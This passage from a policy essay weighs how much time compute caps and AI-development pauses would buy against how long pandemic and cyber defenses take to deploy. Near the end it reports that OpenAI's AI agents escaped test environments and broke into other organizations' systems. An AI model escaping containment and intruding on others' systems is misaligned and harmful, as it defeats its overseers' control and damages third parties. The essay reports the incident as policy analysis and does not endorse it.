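|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making and checking doses for a first volunteer | To 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | To 27 July | 133 |
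| Large trial and emergency authorization | To 18 December | 144 |

The total was 342 days, of which design took two, so a perfect AI designer would have saved only those two days. Delivering a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine to about half the world's people then took nearly as long again, until early November 2021. Delivery would have taken even longer if manufacturers had not made doses before the trial results were in, at the risk of having to throw them away.

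The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries adopted after Covid-19, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a threat. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine would still have taken 207 days without the design step and early trials. The large trial is hard to shorten because it can't end until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. Esvelt suggests combining the early phases and vaccinating the contacts of known cases, who are most likely to be infected, to get results sooner. Regulators would have to agree to these trial designs before an outbreak.

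Preparing between pandemics saves the most time. Researchers can test a vaccine against one virus and later adapt it to a new one from the same family, but this doesn't work for a pathogen with no studied relatives. AI helps most with this preparation. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes a platform that CEPI, an international vaccine funder, is building to identify promising vaccine candidates faster. It also reports that VaxSeer, an AI tool from MIT, chose better flu strains for vaccines than the World Health Organization in nine of ten seasons.

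AI has not removed the later obstacles to developing tests and vaccines. In a survey of people who develop and use diagnostic tests, over 90% named access to patient samples as a critical constraint. Test makers need these samples to check their products. Each country also has its own approval process, and AI cannot shorten the wait for volunteers in vaccine trials to fall ill.

Broad-spectrum drugs work against many viruses, so they could be stockpiled before anyone knows the threat. Esvelt supports them but does not rely on them, because a capable attacker could choose a pathogen that publicly known drugs don't stop. The supply is also limited. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that antiviral candidates were clustered in early development and that treatments had the steepest funding cuts. In 2025 the United States closed its antiviral discovery centers and a program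 for better vaccines. The secretariat concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Its mandate ends in March 2027.

### What could be ready, and when

Nearly two years of Toner's adaptation buffer for AI-assisted biological attacks have passed, and nobody knows how much is left. If open-weight models catch up as quickly in biology as in hacking, the buffer could end between April and July 2027, though the difficulty of laboratory work may protect people for longer.

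The table gives rough estimates of what a government could have in place if it decided now and paid promptly.

| Measure | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | More cities and airports in existing networks | Daily sampling at the busiest travel hubs | Coverage of most large cities worldwide |
| Air cleaning | Properly sized filters in some hospitals and care homes | Far-UVC trial results and firmer safety limits | Clean air in most shared buildings, if rules require it |
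| Respirators | A few million, for hospital and utility staff | Enough for all critical workers in a rich country | Stockpiles in most countries |
| Vaccines and drugs | Little that is new | Tested prototypes for some virus families | A vaccine in about 100 days for familiar families |

None of these defenses could be deployed with time to spare before the buffer ends, which may be next summer. Respirators come closest, but workers would have to rely on them for longer than any other defense. Sequencing might give a month's warning, but Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months to reach authorization, so workers would need to change filters at least once before the first doses arrived. A government that wanted the most protection soonest would buy respirators before improving anything else.

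### Insurance against an unlikely event

Critics can object that these defenses are expensive and that the pandemic they are meant for may never happen. No terrorist has started a pandemic, and a respirator stored in a warehouse for 20 years provides no health benefit during that time.

Masks work equally well against natural pandemics, and the chance of a pandemic is not small once those are included. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of an even chance, within 25 years, of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19, or about 2.7% a year. A $2 billion mask stockpile that lasts ten years costs $200 million a year, so it pays for itself if it would save more than about $7.4 billion in such a pandemic, a small fraction of the trillions that Covid-19 cost the United States.

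Esvelt's other reply is that cleaner air would reduce ordinary disease every year. Common infections cost Americans $300 billion a year, so reducing that by a tenth would save $30 billion annually, even if no one ever attacks. The argument is sound, but the care-home trials have not yet confirmed the benefit it depends on. It also favors the slowest measure, since clean air will take a decade to spread. A mask stockpile could be ready much sooner, but it would bring no return until an emergency. Hospitals could recover some of the money by using the oldest masks in daily work and replacing them with new ones, which would also keep the stock from expiring.

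## How much time a cap on computing power would buy

A government that acted promptly could probably stock masks for its critical workers within three years, but cleaning the air in most shared buildings would take about ten. Supporters of a cap on computing power hope it would provide some of that time. How much it could provide depends on how far the cap is below the computing power a dangerous capability requires, and on how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement.

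### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to *F* operations, and training a model with some dangerous capability takes *X* operations with today's algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, the requirement after *t* years is *X*/*a*ᵗ. It comes within the cap after

*t* = ln(*X*/*F*) / ln *a*

years. The algebra is the same as for a small actor's wait, with the cap in place of the budget. Cheaper chips make no difference here, because the cap counts operations, not dollars.

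If the capability needs 1,000 times the cap, the wait is about 17 years at *a* = 1.5, 6.3 years at *a* = 3 and 3 years at *a* = 10. The wait depends mostly on *a*. At *a* = 3, making the cap ten times stricter adds 2.1 years, while being wrong about *a* could make the wait ten years longer or three years shorter.

The value of *X* is uncertain too. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is 500 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, which gives a wait of 5.7 years at *a* = 3. Kimi K2.5 did as well as Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, and using its figure instead gives a wait of 1.6 years.

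The time a cap buys is also shorter than the wait under the cap, because some capabilities would take time to reach even without one. Suppose the leading developer can use 10²⁶ operations today, its compute grows fourfold a year, and the capability now needs 10²⁷. At *a* = 3, the developer would reach it in about 11 months without a cap. A cap of 10²⁴ makes the wait 6.3 years, so it buys about 5.4 years.

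### Whether algorithms would keep improving

The formula treats *a* as fixed, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow them down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated by how much. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, and calculated how much compute the experiments that introduced each one had required.

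About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under very strict limits, such as a cap of eight H100 chips or of the compute used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Even the transformer took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. The MIRI draft would allow a run 250 times that size without approval.

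Losing half of the improvements would reduce *a* from 3 to about 1.7 and double the wait for a 1,000-fold gap to 12.6 years if they were all equally valuable, but their value varies widely. Sanderson and colleagues found that the most valuable ones mainly benefit large models. Researchers did not necessarily need large models to discover them, however, so a cap could let researchers find such improvements but prevent them from getting the full benefit.

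Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private research of closed companies, so developing an improvement takes more compute than they suggest. Among improvements that needed substantial compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement of this kind will need 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level would begin to slow research more noticeably.

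How much time a cap buys also depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace another and near 0 when more of one is useless without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from staffing, wages and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 using total research compute, and −0.10, effectively zero, using the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that each company could run.

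The data cannot show which version is right, because they include only 27 yearly observations and rely on a rough assumption about research compute. If the second version is right, a cap on the size of single runs has a drawback. It makes frontier models smaller, so frontier-size experiments need less compute. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 runs of 10²⁴ operations a year, so compute for experiments would hardly be scarce. This is a good reason to also limit the total compute a company spends on research, which the MIRI draft does indirectly through monitoring and research bans. A Substack essay by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends capping total research compute and using the limit on single runs only as a backstop.

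### When ideas get harder to find

If a cap freezes research compute, progress may also slow by itself as researchers use up the easier ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model in which the growth rate of efficiency *A* depends on experimental compute and falls in proportion to *A*ᵝ. A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If experimental compute stays constant and efficiency is growing by a factor of *a* a year when the cap starts, their equation gives

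*t* = [(*X*/*F*)ᵝ − 1] / (*β* ln *a*).

As *β* approaches zero, this becomes the simpler formula. The table gives the wait in years for a 1,000-fold gap at illustrative values of *β*.

| Starting *a* | *β* near 0 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 | 25 | 57 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.3 | 10 |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported in 2025, imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model projects that AI able to do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years if the AI must succeed 80% of the time. The relationship between compute and time horizon roughly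 held within two families of open models, but the researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

Their model assumes that compute, not labor, limits research, so AI researchers cannot speed up progress by themselves. Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption hard to accept in full. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more research compute to keep its faster researchers busy.

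Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a company that lost 90% of its research compute would at first progress at about 35% of its former speed. To recover its old pace, it would need 6.6 times as much research labor. AI systems could supply some of that labor, but they need compute too.

A cap could slow algorithmic progress even with a large supply of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training compute as a possible bottleneck because past algorithms have helped large runs most, so gains could stall if runs stop growing. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest reductions in compute below the frontier. The compute needed for modest capabilities fell up to 8,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared across the industry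 raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. A cap would push every developer into that range below the frontier. But some of the reductions there probably came from learning from stronger models, and no new stronger models would appear under a worldwide cap.

On this evidence, a government should not plan on *a* falling much below 3 in the first few years of a cap. Many improvements come from experiments that need little computing power, AI adds research labor, and the overall rate before any cap may be well above 3 once post-training improvements are included. A 1,000-fold gap would then buy about six years at most, and perhaps only three.

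### How leaks shorten the wait

Someone who evades the cap trains with more than *F* operations, and someone who copies from a stronger model needs fewer than *X*. If either number changes by a factor of *k* in this way, the wait shrinks by ln *k* / ln *a* years. The table shows the effect of hidden clusters, assuming *a* = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ operations, the chip speed in the MIRI draft and a run lasting one year.

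| Hidden H100s | Multiple of the cap | Years lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 5.2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find the largest of these but are unsure about the middle one. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. Few criminals could pay that, but a small state or a wealthy company could assemble a cluster from smuggled chips or chips sold before the cap, so officials would have to trace old sales as well as police new ones.

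Copying a model is cheaper than hiding chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says that distillation or the theft of weights could wipe out much of a national lead overnight. This is a serious problem if one country stops training stronger models and another continues. If nobody trains anything stronger than today's models, distillation can spread only abilities that already exist. No cap can delay access to a model that anyone can already download.

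Developers can also get more out of a model without training a larger one. For example, a larger token budget let GPT-5.3 Codex handle much longer hacking tasks. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that this shift from larger training runs to more computing at run time undermines rules based on training compute, such as the threshold in California's AI safety law. An attacker would still have to pay for each long run, so this way around a cap helps rich actors more than poor ones.

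One way to avoid erosion is to limit performance instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If algorithms improve, a developer can reach the perplexity limit with less compute but is still not allowed to cross it.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but identifies two gaps. Post-training could keep improving models that are already good at predicting text, and researchers would accumulate better algorithms that nobody was using. At *a* = 3, three years of unused progress amounts to a 27-fold gain. A thief could steal the algorithms, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended.

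### The pauses of 2026

In late 2026, leading companies voluntarily slowed some of their work. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model reliably do what people intend) (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

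The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the cap on computing power would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.

In the project's model, a company's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Experiments raise that efficiency, and better AI speeds up the research. Anthropic postponed one pretraining run but did not stop its research, so efficiency kept improving and the run can use the improved methods when it starts. The delay slows progress mainly because researchers don't have the new model's help in the meantime. If that model would have made research 5% faster, for instance, a 42-day delay would lose about two days of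 progress.

A six-week delay can therefore matter a lot in a race between companies while giving a hospital very little extra time to install defenses. The estimate is for capabilities that are still some way off. If the delayed model would have been the first to cross a dangerous threshold, the cap could delay that crossing by nearly six weeks, unless a rival crossed it first.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day period. The table lists estimates for these measures and a stricter one.

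| Measure | Modeled delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Research on capabilities limited to 15% of compute | About a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI |

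The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that companies log every job on their chips, publish what share goes to making AI more capable, and let an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example company, that share starts at 64%, so the cap would cut it by more than three quarters.

Waiting periods cause more delay than postponing a single training run because they apply to each new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their result is not an independent check. The project's forecasters expect AI to fully automate AI research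 in 2027, and a model in which progress speeds up less could give quite different delays. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) on balance favor combining a cap on research compute with a deployment lag, because the cap slows progress at once and the lag works better over the long term.

OpenAI's experience was less orderly. After its AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, the company lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, according to Parrack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and had to use the extra time for serious safeguards. Defenders such as water companies cannot plan around a pause that starts after an accident and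 ends when one developer decides.

### One country or many

A cap in one country can delay a capability only until developers elsewhere reach it. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China continued at full speed, an American cap could delay a capability by roughly that long, even if the formula gave six years.

A domestic slowdown might do somewhat better, for two reasons. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill or steal. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He estimates that a leading American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the United States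 could give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep pace.

Lifland thinks years of slowdown are necessary and that only an international agreement can provide them. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The MIRI draft aims for a similar delay and also limits research to keep *a* low. By the formula, a treaty with a 1,000-fold gap would still provide about five years at *a* = 3, far more than any voluntary measure so far, but only if inspectors found the hidden clusters.

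### Setting the time against the defenses

The table matches each policy with defenses that could be ready in the time it buys, if defenders started when it did.

| Time bought | Policy that might buy it | Defenses that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days | One delayed pretraining run | At most one browser update |
| 2–5 months | 60- to 90-day waiting periods | Several browser updates, and fixes for routers and phones |
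| 1 year | 15% limit on capabilities research | One round of yearly factory maintenance, the new American DNA-screening rules, masks for hospital and utility staff |
| About 5 years | Multilateral cap with a 1,000-fold gap, *a* = 3 | Masks for all critical workers, tested vaccine prototypes for some virus families |
| Over 10 years | The same cap if *a* fell to 1.5 | Clean air in most shared buildings |

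The one-year row looks like the best tradeoff. A year is enough time for most measures that depend on money and administration, and gaining it requires no treaty, though American companies would probably have to give up most of their lead. Even a multilateral cap would not provide enough time for clean air unless algorithmic progress slowed sharply.

A cap on computing power would not help against GLM-5.3, which has already spread. It could delay an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra only if it stopped developers from reaching that level, which OpenAI has already shown is possible. In biology, a cap could still delay models that give novices better help, so the extra year would be worth more there.

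### Whether a cap would also hold back defenders

Defenders use AI too, to find flaws in their software and test their networks. A cap that delays the next generation of models also delays the next generation of defensive tools. If criminals or a hostile state evade the cap, defenders lose more than attackers.

The usual reply is that a company can train less and run more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that companies move compute from automated AI research to applications or to safety and resilience once that research becomes dangerous enough. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute away from research raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51% and nearly triples the share that runs filters against misuse. Parrack argues that slowing research while continuing deployment would leave the United States enough compute to run several AI defenders for each Chinese AI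 attacker.

This is a good answer to the objection where people and procedures cause most of the delay, as they did with open-source fixes and Covid-19 vaccines. Slowing all research also gives defenders more time to install the defenses they already have before the next threat arrives.

The reply is weaker for defenses that nobody has invented yet. For example, a more capable model might sooner give DNA suppliers a way to judge entirely new proteins. Regulators could exempt a specialized model for that purpose, but they would have to guard it closely, because software that recognizes new toxins could also help someone design them.
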